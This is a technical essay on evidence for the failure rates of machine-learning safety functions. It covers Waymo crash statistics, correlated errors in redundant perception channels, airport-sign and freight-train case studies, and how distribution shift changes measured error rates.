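If the true rate equals the claimed limit and entries are independent, six or more entries will occur in only 1.7 percent of four-week periods. If the true rate is four times the limit, the average is eight entries, and the alarm has an 81 percent chance of going off within the first four weeks. At that rate of two entries a week, if one entry in 100 injures someone, the fleet would go nearly a year, on average, before the first injury. The alarm would probably go off many months earlier.

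Waymo's real incidents came in clusters, with five in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. Clusters are likely when many cars with the same software encounter the same roadworks. The operator could count each closure once, however many cars entered it. It would also help to divide that count by the number of closures encountered rather than by miles driven. Otherwise, a busy season for roadworks could set off the alarm even if the software was no worse.

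An indicator is useful only if someone responds to it, as Waymo's safety committee did in the spring when it restricted freeway driving after reviewing the entries. The same kind of failure returned after the software update, so a warning does not guarantee a successful repair. Indicators also cover only the problems someone thought to count, such as closed lanes. Collisions can reveal causes that nobody listed, but only after the harm has happened.

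### Evidence that comes after exposure

Field results cannot justify the first release of a system, because there are none yet. Waymo accepts this and uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. After release, it uses the crash comparison to check that decision.

An operator can limit the exposure by starting with trained drivers at the wheel, as Waymo is now doing on freeways. But a supervised car's crash record partly reflects the supervisor. Waymo also cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument is sound if the cars are already safer, but an operator cannot know that from field data on the first day.

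Judging a system by harm in the field is harder when few units are in use. Fifty robots running day and night, with dangerous failures at the highest rate the buyer allows, would together average one such failure about every 23 years, and injuries would be rarer still.

### Rare harms and changing software

Even Waymo's mileage leaves the worst outcomes uncertain. The 95 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes comes from about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, which is still a large benefit. Waymo gives no separate figure for fatal crashes, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. (The number of miles needed depends on how rare the harm is and how large a difference the analyst wants to detect.)

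Analysts can use minor crashes to estimate the risk of fatal ones, since minor crashes accumulate much faster. This works only if the ratio of minor to fatal crashes is roughly the same for driverless cars as for human drivers. That is uncertain, because Jang found that driverless cars have a different mix of crashes. Single-vehicle crashes made up only 0.19 to 0.56 times as large a share of their crashes as of human drivers' crashes. Waymo also offers evidence from simulations. When it reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistically the simulation represents the road and the other driver.

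The software also changes while the miles accumulate. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Fortune this makes firm conclusions difficult. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault in which cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. The fault affected software from only about eleven weeks of 2025.

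Waymo replies that recent miles dominate its total, that safety researchers routinely combine versions of a technology, and that smaller samples would give less certain results. The first point is correct, since more than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026. But combining versions can hide a bad one. If a new release doubled the injury rate over ten million miles, a distance the fleet covered in less than three weeks at its early-2026 pace, the overall reduction would fall only from 82.1 to about 81.5 percent.

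Looking at that release alone would work better. The operator would expect about 13 injury crashes instead of 7. An alarm set at 12 would catch the change 69 percent of the time, and would have a 4 percent chance of going off if nothing had changed.

### Harm that moves from one group to another

Harm to some people can increase even when the overall risk balance is positive. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would injure 20 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total injuries would fall by 40 percent, but twice as many pedestrians would be hurt. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* therefore recommends considering how the risk is distributed, especially whether it rises for vulnerable road users.

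Waymo's data show no such shift for the groups it reports separately. Injury crashes fell by 93 percent for pedestrians, 86 percent for cyclists and 82 percent for motorcyclists. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, at 48 percent. These now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth in the benchmark. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang studied, another vehicle hit the driverless car about eight times as often as the driverless car hit another vehicle. People in the cars behind therefore benefit less than pedestrians do, although they are also safer than before.

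Harm to a small group may barely change the total. If Waymo's count had included freeways and its cars had injured ten road workers in ten separate crashes, the overall reduction would have fallen by only about one percentage point. Reporting road workers' injuries separately would reveal the problem. But the group is so small that a reliable injury rate would take a very long time to establish, and counting how often the cars enter closed lanes is quicker.

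Koopman (2024) instead proposes accepting a system only if a safety case shows that it meets every safety constraint. Under this rule, fewer crashes in San Francisco could not compensate for driving through roadworks. But no large fleet will obey a constraint such as "stay out of closed lanes" every time, so someone must decide how many violations to allow. That limit is again a failure rate, for a particular behaviour in particular conditions.

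## Whether errors are independent of one another

An operator can check a limit on closed-lane entries by counting them. A limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour is too strict to check by counting, so designers usually try to reach it by multiplying error probabilities. If a model misses a person in one image in ten, the chance of missing them in seven images in a row is 0.1⁷, or 10⁻⁷. This calculation is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning that a miss in one image does not change the chance of a miss in the next.

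The five views rely to different degrees on the assumption that errors are independent. Engineers who give the model a share of the failure budget need it most, because per-image error rates are far too high for any SIL. Those who regard the errors as design faults expect them to recur in the next image and in a second copy of the model. Statistical testers can avoid the problem by counting whole approaches instead of images, and crash counts already include the effect of shared errors. Estimating each situation separately helps somewhat, because errors that cluster over a year may be nearly independent within one kind of weather.

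### Twelve images of one airport sign

Pai's aviation example shows how much the assumption of independent errors matters. A camera system on a taxiing aircraft detects "no entry" signs and warns the crew. Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, which aviation rules allow up to 10⁻³ times per flight hour. The safety analysis allows missed signs at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai halves this because an average flight passes two signs, so the probability of missing a sign in a taxi operation must be below 2 × 10⁻⁴.

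The camera has to find the sign from at most 85 metres away. At 30 knots, the pilot's reaction time and the braking distance use up about 66 of those metres, which leaves roughly 1.2 seconds. The neural network examines 12 images in that time, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, in any order. It therefore misses a sign when the network misses it in seven or more images. If the network misses each image independently with probability q, then:

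P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(12 − k), summed over k from 7 to 12

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The result equals the target when q is about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. With q at 0.1, the system misses about one sign in 20,000 (5 × 10⁻⁵).

If the errors are completely dependent, the network detects a given sign in all 12 images or in none. It still misses 10 percent of images, but it also misses 10 percent of signs.

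Reality probably lies between these extremes. Suppose 1 percent of signs appear in difficult conditions, such as glare, where the network misses each image with probability 0.6. The probability is 0.095 for all other signs. The average is still 0.1, and the errors are independent within each group. About two thirds of the difficult signs have seven or more missed images, so the system misses about 0.7 percent of all signs.

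| How misses on the same sign are related | Share of signs missed | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.005% | A quarter |
| Signs vary gradually in difficulty | 0.08% | Nearly 4 times |
| 1% of signs are difficult | 0.67% | 33 times |
| Completely dependent | 10% | 500 times |

The network misses 10 percent of images in every row, so a test that reports only the per-image rate cannot distinguish between them.

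The two middle rows also have the same correlation between misses in any two images of the same sign, about 0.03 on a scale where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. (The second row assumes that difficulty follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1.) At a correlation of 0.03, which an engineer might reasonably dismiss as negligible, the system misses 15 times as many signs as under independence in one case and 133 times as many in the other.

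Better performance in ordinary conditions would hardly help, because the system would still miss 0.67 percent of signs even if the network never missed an image in those conditions. But if the network missed 25 percent of the images of difficult signs instead of 60 percent, the system would miss about 0.018 percent of all signs and meet the target.

### Whether the requirement meets the target "by construction"

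Pai acknowledges that the 12 images are not independent, since they show the same scene in quick succession, but still defends the derivation. Pai argues that random behaviour lies between that of the best possible network, which is right on every image, and that of the worst, which is consistently wrong. Because the requirements are derived mathematically from the target by assuming random behaviour, Pai concludes that they meet the target "by construction", and that any systematic behaviour verified to meet the requirements will also meet the target.

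This is correct for the full list of requirements, but only because the list includes the target for missed signs itself. The per-image requirement alone does not guarantee the result, because the network with 1 percent difficult signs averages 0.1 but misses the target by a factor of 33. If consistent errors are worse than random ones, a derivation that assumes random errors cannot cover them.

Developers therefore need to heed Pai's warning that they may assume independence to set the requirements, but not to show that a system meets them. They have to test against every requirement with realistic, correlated data. The 0.1 is a reasonable goal for the engineers who train the network, but evidence that the system meets the target has to come from counting missed signs.

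The problem is worse when danger comes from a long run of misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracking software loses the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. If the detector missed one image in ten independently, the chance of missing a given run of 14 images would be 10⁻¹⁴. If the chance of a miss rose to 90 percent after each missed image, the detector could still miss one image in ten overall, but the chance of missing all 14 would be 0.1 × 0.9¹³, or about 2.5 percent.

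### How many independent images a test contains

Correlation also reduces the information in a test. Someone who photographs the same crouching person 100 times has learned much less than someone who photographs 100 people. The effective sample size, the equivalent number of independent observations, measures this loss. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the formula for n observations with the same correlation ρ between every pair:

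effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The formula follows from the variance of the number of successes, which is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large as for independent observations. If ρ is 0.5, the 100 photographs count as about two independent observations. More photographs of the same person would not help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ.

Pai calculates that developers need about 26,400 independent images to estimate the per-image miss rate to within 0.012, with at most a 0.1 percent chance of a larger error. If they collect 12 images of each sign and the correlation between images of the same sign is 0.5, each set of 12 counts as 1.85 independent images. They would then need roughly 172,000 images of 14,300 signs.

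In a video, the correlation usually fades as images get further apart. Autocorrelation is the correlation between a measurement and a later one in the same series. If ρ₁ is the autocorrelation one image apart, ρ₂ two images apart and so on, a long recording shrinks by this factor:

1 + 2 × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)

For the detector that has a 90 percent chance of missing again after a miss, the factor is 17. An hour of video at ten images a second contains 36,000 images, but they are equivalent to about 2,100 independent ones.

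The factor can vary greatly between recordings. *Does it matter which Gaussians you pick in 4D Gaussian streaming?* (2026) measured it for an image-quality score and found about 6 frames in one video and 47 in another, where the scene changed more slowly. If a safety camera's errors behaved like that score, an hour of video would count as 6,000 images in the first case and fewer than 800 in the second.

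*Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar* (2025) applies this kind of correction to recordings from a moving radar sensor. The researchers also chose test routes in different places from the training routes, so that the model could not benefit from having seen the same buildings. Neither precaution shows how the model performs in conditions missing from the recordings. Thumm and colleagues' correction for overlapping poses had the same limit.

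### Two channels that find the same inputs difficult

Designers also multiply failure probabilities across redundant channels, such as two cameras with different models. The earlier formula for a single model extends to two. If e₁(x) and e₂(x) are the chances that each channel fails on input x, then:

P(both fail) = Σ P(x) × e₁(x) × e₂(x), summed over all inputs x

Suppose two cameras never miss anyone in clear air, and each misses one person in ten in fog. If 1 percent of approaches happen in fog, each camera misses the person in one approach in 1,000 overall, and multiplying the two rates gives one in a million for both missing. But both miss the person in one in 100 of the approaches in fog, which is one in 10,000 of all approaches. The true rate is 100 times the product, even though the cameras' errors in fog are independent. This can happen to channels that share no parts or code, as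 long as the same conditions raise the error rates of both.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the joint failure probability in terms of the channels' average failure probabilities, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If one channel fails on 10 percent of inputs and the other on 5 percent, both fail on 0.5 percent when their errors are independent. The maximum is 5 percent, which occurs when the better channel never fails alone. When failures are rarer, even a weak correlation can account for most joint failures. If each channel fails on one input in 1,000, a correlation of 0.01 makes joint failures about 11 times as frequent as under independence.

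### Six channels on a freight train

Gleirscher and colleagues' design for driverless freight trains depends heavily on errors being independent. Each obstacle-detection module has two channels with separate cameras and processors, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train carries three such modules, with differently trained networks and different image-processing software, and it brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. A dangerous failure therefore normally requires all six channels to miss the same obstacle.

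From published performance data, they assume that each channel misses 4 percent of obstacles. If the two channels in a module are independent, the module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. The train meets an obstacle, or conditions that degrade the images, twice in 24 hours. The rate of dangerous failures is then:

(2/24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is almost 300 times lower than the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷. A single module would have a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ by the same formula. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵ for this, but the error does not affect the final result.)

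Gleirscher and colleagues propose testing whether the two channels in a module are independent, rather than assuming that they are. They first identify which pixels each channel needed to reach its answer, then apply a chi-squared test, a standard check for a statistical relationship, to the two sets of pixels. If the test shows a dependence, developers retrain the network on other data or change its structure.

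Passing this test is weak evidence that the channels' errors are independent, because the test compares which parts of the input the channels use, not when they fail. Two channels might both miss a grey boulder at dusk even though they rely on different pixels, and channels that rely on the same outline of an obstacle might still fail on different occasions.

The paper assumes that the three modules are independent because their training and software differ, and its calculation makes no allowance for shared errors. It expects at least one channel in a module to detect fog, snow or sand and stop the train. It also assumes that development to SIL 4 makes ordinary software faults negligible. The result is restricted to speeds of up to 120 kilometres per hour. The paper acknowledges that the European railway standard accepts redundancy only against random hardware faults, so certification would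 have to rely on UL 4600.

Even a small share of common errors would push the failure rate above 10⁻⁷ per hour. To stay below that limit, all six channels can miss the same obstacle no more than once in about 830,000 obstacles. Each channel misses 4 percent of obstacles, so only about one in 33,000 of its misses can be common to all six. The simplified method in ISO 13849-1 assumes a common share of 2 percent for hardware. If 2 percent of each channel's misses were common to all six, the rate would be about 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is higher than SIL 1 permits and roughly 200,000 times the calculated rate.

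### How often different models fail together

Recent measurements suggest that errors are unlikely to be nearly independent. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran five object detectors of different designs on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. One detector made at least one error in 31 percent of images, and all five made errors on the same image in 23 percent.

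That comparison exaggerates the overlap, because two detectors may fail on different objects in the same image. Counted by object, the first detector was wrong in 19 percent of cases, and all five were wrong in 4.4 percent. If the other four were about as accurate as the first and all errors were independent, all five would be wrong in about 0.03 percent of cases, less than a hundredth of the observed rate. These errors include false alarms as well as missed objects, so the 4.4 percent is not a dangerous failure rate.

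Using a detector with a different design sometimes reduced shared errors. When Nagao and Machida paired the first detector, YOLOv8n, with a close relative from the YOLO family, both were wrong in 15.6 percent of cases. They also paired it with two detectors of different designs, and the figure was 7.8 percent with FCOS but 15.3 percent with SSD. A detector's architecture is therefore a poor guide to which errors it will share with another.

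They also ran YOLOv8n on images from five cameras spaced 30 centimetres apart. The model was wrong on all five images in 9.7 percent of cases, more than twice the rate for five different detectors using one camera. For the factory robot, a second camera beside the first would probably help less than a second model, though either would leave many shared errors.

Most of the other measurements concern language models. In Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, the data cover more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Progress in accuracy may therefore reduce the benefit of combining models. (These figures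 describe which error two failing models make, and do not show how often both fail.)

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, among 15 models, those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, an even higher figure. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote often went to a wrong answer.

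Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the effective sample size formula to estimate how many independent models a group of nine was equivalent to. The models came from seven families and judged how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The study treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, but people disagreed on many items, so some of the shared errors may have been defensible answers.

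In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 percent, compared with the 2.3 percent predicted from correlations between pairs of models. Some of the 17 may have faulty answer keys, which would look the same as a shared failure. But Chen also proved that, with three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all of them fail. The two middle rows of the airport-sign table illustrate this. An engineer who measured the correlation between every pair of the freight train's six channels would still not know how often all six fail together.

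Choosing models from different developers does not reliably reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues studied how often two models both accept the same false claim, using classifiers that read the models' internal activity. The error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But with one type of classifier, shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The models' individual error rates affected shared acceptance about as much as the correlation did.

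*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) makes a stronger case for redundancy. It repeats a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programmers working separately wrote versions of the same program and many of the versions failed on the same inputs. In the new experiment, AI agents wrote 48 versions, and each was tested on a million random inputs. A single version failed 387 times on average. When three versions voted, the average fell to 131. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

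Voting therefore removed two thirds of the failures, but if the errors had been independent, fewer than one failure in a million would have remained. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring redundancy by dividing the gain from voting by the gain expected under independence. Ron and colleagues' groups of three would score about 66 percent on that measure. However, a safety calculation depends on the failures that remain, and these groups failed almost 300 times as often as independence predicts.

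These studies mostly use difficult questions that single models often get wrong, and none of them measures a safety function with rare failures, so they cannot provide a correlation for the robot or the train. They do show that different training, suppliers or designs do not by themselves justify multiplying failure probabilities.

### Evidence for a particular system

For successive images, the most direct evidence is a count of failed demands. If testers show the airport system 1,000 separate signs and 1 percent of signs are difficult, they should expect about seven misses, whereas they would probably see none if errors were independent. Dependence of that size is therefore easy to detect. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the system meets the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ requires about 15,000 signs without a miss. The signs must also come from different places and conditions in realistic proportions,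 because a test at one sunny airport may include none of the difficult ones.

Testers need to run all redundant channels on the same inputs and record which fail on each one. For the freight train, if errors are independent, both channels of a module should miss about 16 of 10,000 obstacles. If they both missed 40, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A result near 16 would support multiplying the miss rates for that pair, but not for all six channels. For all six, testers need to count the obstacles that every channel misses and calculate a confidence bound on the rate of these shared misses, as Chen does for language models.

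If no obstacle among 10,000 was missed by all six, they could claim with 95 percent confidence that all six miss fewer than 3 in 10,000. At two obstacles a day, that supports a rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. To support 10⁻⁷, they would need about 2.5 million obstacles. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) reached a similar conclusion for cars. It estimated that testing would need at least 1.5 billion frames, even with correlations of 0.01 between the failures of redundant subsystems.

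Testers can find shared failures faster by testing in fog, in low sun and with unusual obstacles. They can then weight the results by how often those conditions occur. They should also investigate the cause of each shared failure. If both models learned from images in which annotators had overlooked people behind pallets, more random testing will mainly measure the effect of that mistake, while new labels could correct it.

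Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give models two opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If two models both accept both claims, they have certainly made a common error. The share of such cases is a lower bound on the rate of shared errors, but a low value does not show independence, because the test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

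If the evidence does not support independence, the designer can still put an upper limit on the combined miss rate. All channels together cannot miss more obstacles than the best channel misses alone, so the train's six channels together miss at most 4 percent, however correlated their errors are. To claim a lower rate, the designer can assume, as hardware engineers do, that a certain share of misses is common to all channels, and use the joint tests to show that the true share is no higher.

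## Whether a rate measured in one environment holds in another

A failure count reflects the conditions in which testers recorded it. The robot's developers may have spent a year recording every approach the camera missed in one factory, but the buyer will install the camera in another. Whether the developers' figure applies there depends on how the two factories differ.

### How an environment can change

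The buyer's factory may have the same conditions in different proportions, such as more work at night. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, call this covariate shift: the inputs change in frequency, but each input still has the same right answer. In label shift, the subject of *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025), the right answers change in frequency, and the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. If twice as many people approach the robot but look and move as before, the camera misses the same share of them, and dangerous failures per hour double.

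In concept drift, the correct answer for the same input changes. Suppose the buyer fits a faster arm, which has to stop when a person is three metres away instead of two. For an image of a person at 2.5 metres, "keep moving" used to be right and is now a dangerous failure. Everyone knows about this change, so the developers can score their old images again with the new distance, but such changes are often unannounced.

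The buyer's factory may also have conditions that the developers never tested, such as flashes from a welding bay. This is covariate shift too by the usual definitions, but it needs separate treatment because the old tests contain no information about those conditions.

### Reweighting a measured rate

If only the proportions change, the developers can calculate the new rate from the old tests:

new rate = Σ (new share of the condition) × (failure rate in that condition)

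Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 percent, and a tester with the opposite mix measures 86 percent. Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats in Germany at about three to four, which gives an accuracy of 90.7 percent. Either tester could have reached that figure by reweighting the results to match the German ratio. But the first tester's 100 dogs would then have to represent 43 percent of the animals, so the reweighted figure from 1,000 photographs is only about as precise as one from 330 randomly chosen photographs.

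Someone still has to find the shares for the new environment. For driverless trains, Wiesbrock proposes that engineers state how often each condition occurs and how the conditions are related, for example that it is warmer in summer than in winter. Algorithms then calculate how often combinations of conditions occur.

The next table applies the formula to the robot, with invented figures.

| Condition | Share of approaches, old factory | Share of approaches, new factory | Approaches missed |
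|---|---|---|---|
| Good daylight | 90% | 60% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Night lighting | 9% | 36% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low sun | 1% | 4% | 1 in 1,000 |

The camera misses 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ of approaches in the old factory and 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ in the new one, a rate nearly three times as high.

An assessor who knows only the overall rate can still set a limit. If no condition becomes more than w times as common, then no term in the sum grows by more than a factor of w, and so:

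new rate ≤ w × old rate

Night lighting and low sun both become four times as common, so w is 4 and the new rate can be at most 1.12 × 10⁻⁴. Each SIL band covers a factor of ten, so a w of 10 costs at most one level. (For a rate per hour, any increase in the number of approaches multiplies the result again.)

The bound holds only if w also covers differences within each condition. Suppose people in dark overalls make up 1 percent of night approaches in the old factory and 50 percent in the new one. Night approaches are four times as common in the new factory, so night approaches by people in dark overalls are 200 times as common. If the camera misses mainly those people, the assessor has to use a w of 200.

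For a condition absent from the tests, no finite w exists. If welding flashes accompany 0.5 percent of approaches in the new factory and the camera misses one person in ten during a flash, the overall miss rate is 5.8 × 10⁻⁴. That is about 20 times the old rate and five times the supposed limit. A cautious assessor can assume that the model always fails in untested conditions. If these make up a share u of the demands, the limit becomes:

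new rate ≤ w × old rate + u

This rule is hard to satisfy when the target is strict. The robot's buyer can accept 5 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per approach, so untested conditions could make up no more than five approaches in a billion, and nobody could show that this is true of an ordinary factory.

A new mix of conditions can also weaken the evidence that software is reliable, even if the software itself is no worse. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) assigns a failure probability of 1/(t + 2) to a class of inputs that has passed t tests. Suppose a common class has passed 998 tests and a rare one has passed 8. Their estimated failure probabilities are then 0.001 and 0.1. If the rare class makes up 1 percent of demands, the overall estimate is about 0.002. If its share rises to 10 percent, the estimate rises to about 0.011, even though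 no test has failed. Another 82 successful tests of the rare class would bring it back to about 0.002.

### Measured losses in new weather

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance five object detectors lost in new conditions. They trained the detectors on 12,424 road images taken in clear daylight, then tested them, without further training, on another collection with fog, rain, snow and night scenes. They scored each detector by its average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false reports, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people.

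| Condition | Test images | Loss compared with clear daylight |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 490 | 0–3% |
| Snow | 496 | 16–24% |
| Rain | 1,661 | 19–35% |
| Night | 487 | 50–63% |

Average performance therefore held up in fog. But YOLO11m, one of the best detectors, found 55 percent of people in clear daylight, 45 percent in fog and 36 percent at night. Its average helped to hide the loss in fog because it scored better on buses there than in clear weather, although the fog images contained only 23 buses. An engineer who wants to protect pedestrians should look at the figures for people instead of the average.

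The clear images and the bad-weather images came from different collections, so some of the loss may be due to different streets or a different camera rather than the weather. The bad-weather collection also has normal-condition views of the same places, which would make a fairer baseline.

A percentage loss in accuracy is also a poor measure of how much the failure rate has changed. A component whose accuracy falls from 99.9 to 99 percent loses less than 1 percent of its accuracy but fails ten times as often.

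### New cities and new sensors

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, found a much larger effect when they looked at rare failures. They trained a driving model only on recordings from Boston and ran it on recordings from three areas of Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. The model plans the car's path for the next three seconds. The researchers checked whether the planned path would hit anything, but no real car followed it.

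| Area | Average error in planned position | Plans that would cause a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% |

The average error roughly doubled, while the collision rate rose by a factor of about 10 to 50. These factors are uncertain because the Boston rate is so small that rounding affects them, but rounding cannot explain an increase this large. The three areas also differ. Queenstown and One-North have almost the same average error, yet the collision rate in One-North is more than four times as high. A collision rate measured only in Queenstown would have been wrong for the rest of the city.

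Fang and colleagues then let the model adjust a small share of its parameters as it drove, which lowered the collision rates to between 0.06 and 0.47 percent. All three rates remained well above Boston's, and the adjusted model's failure rate has to be measured separately.

The size of the loss depends on the model and how developers train it. *RoCA* (2025) reports a method that cut another Boston-trained model's collision rate in Singapore by more than half, to 0.211 percent, without adjusting the model there.

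Changing the sensor can affect how well a component works, even on the same streets. LightLoc estimates a vehicle's position from laser scans, and its feature extractor was trained on data from one type of scanner. *LightLoc++* (2026) reports that it worked well on recordings from a similar scanner but fell much further behind conventional methods on recordings from other types. Those recordings also came from other places, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scanner. To avoid this problem in training, the developers of LightLoc++ collected 219 kilometres of scans from three types of scanner that recorded the same streets at the same time.

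### Slow change over months

A model's environment can also change when the model hasn't been moved. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation. Their parameters and decision thresholds stayed the same after release, but in all four the predicted risks drifted away from the observed ones. Changes in hospital routine, such as data that arrived late or not at all, were more strongly associated with the deterioration than changes in the patients were. This was an observational study in one organisation, so it can't prove the cause, but it suggests that an operational profile should cover how data reach the model as well as which patients arrive.

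In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), an unchanged fraud detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed fraud and false alarms, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods. The steepest fall came as the share of fraudulent cases dropped from 3.49 to 3.13 percent. When fraud is rarer, a larger share of alarms are false, even if the detector behaves exactly as before. But a change of that size can lower F1 by at most about 11 percent, less than half of the loss. Retraining raised the final score only to 0.22.

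Such decline is common but not certain. An often-quoted study by Vela and colleagues found it in 91 percent of 128 combinations of model and data set. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading this figure as the share of medical AI tools that will get worse.

Holzinger and Colletti tested which models stay accurate longest, using school portraits from 1905 to 2013, product reviews and scientific abstracts. The models that were most accurate on data from their training period usually lost accuracy fastest, because they relied on details that later changed, such as hairstyles. Models built on general-purpose pretrained networks were less accurate at first but declined more slowly. A buyer who chooses the model with the best test result may therefore get the one whose accuracy drops most on later data.

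### Estimating the new error rate without labels

The direct way to find the new rate is to label a random sample from the new site. Labeling can be slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate the rate without it.

Importance weighting automates the reweighting calculation. As Leest and colleagues explain, it gives an old labelled example more weight if inputs like it are more common in the new data. The method assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same, so it fails under concept drift. It also can't account for new inputs that are unlike any in the old data.

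Other methods use the model's confidence. If a detector is on average 90 percent confident at the new site, the simplest estimate is that it is right 90 percent of the time there. A refinement sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old examples below it equals the known error rate. The share of new examples below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate at the new site. Both methods assume that confidence and correctness are related in the same way at both sites.

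*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* tests these methods on 71 hourly radar recordings of the sea off Yantai, China, made over less than three days as the waves changed. The researchers trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and estimated each detector's error rate on the other 70. The table shows how far the estimates were from the true rates, with low, medium and high error rates weighted equally.

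| Method | Target or no target | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32 points | 38 points |
| Confidence threshold | 27 points | 31–32 points |
| Comparison with training labels | 3.8 points | 9.5 points |
| The same, with a threshold | 2.2 points | 6.2 points |

The confidence methods performed worst in the conditions where the detectors also performed worst, because the detectors were often confident in their wrong answers. An operator who relied on these methods would have received the most reassuring estimates in those conditions.

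The better methods compare the detector's outputs with the shares of each class in the training data. If 10 percent of the training examples were ships and the detector now reports 30 percent, these methods count the excess as error. That is right only if ships are still as common as they were in the training data. If they had become three times as common, the methods would count correct detections as errors. Misses and false alarms can also cancel out, since a detector that confidently misses ten ships and reports ten that don't exist still gives the right total. And an estimate that is off by two percentage points can show that a detector's accuracy has dropped sharply, but not whether it misses one person in 1,000 or one in 10,000.

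Confidence is even less useful for finding missed objects. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* that a missed vehicle has no detection box and therefore no confidence score. In Mahin and colleagues' tests, the smallest detector lost 58 percent of its detection score at night, yet its confidence matched the correctness of its reported boxes slightly better than in daylight. Those boxes were about as reliable as their confidence scores suggested, but the detector missed too many objects.

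Developers can also train a second model and treat disagreement between the two as a sign of error. According to the radar paper, this method misses every error the two models share.

Thumm and colleagues sized the spheres around a person's joints with conformal prediction, which requires new examples to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. One adaptation for a changed distribution weights the held-out examples, under the same assumptions as importance weighting. Without weights, the earlier bound still applies. If no condition becomes more than w times as common, an error probability of 10⁻⁴ can rise to at most w × 10⁻⁴.

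Another adaptation uses a separate threshold for each condition. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) investigates whether a detector can recover lost objects by accepting less confident detections in bad weather. The method aims to bound the expected share of missed objects and to report how many false alarms this adds. It needs labelled images for each kind of weather, and these are scarce. With n labelled images, the bound can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), so the 101 real images in one public fog collection couldn't support a bound below about 1 percent.

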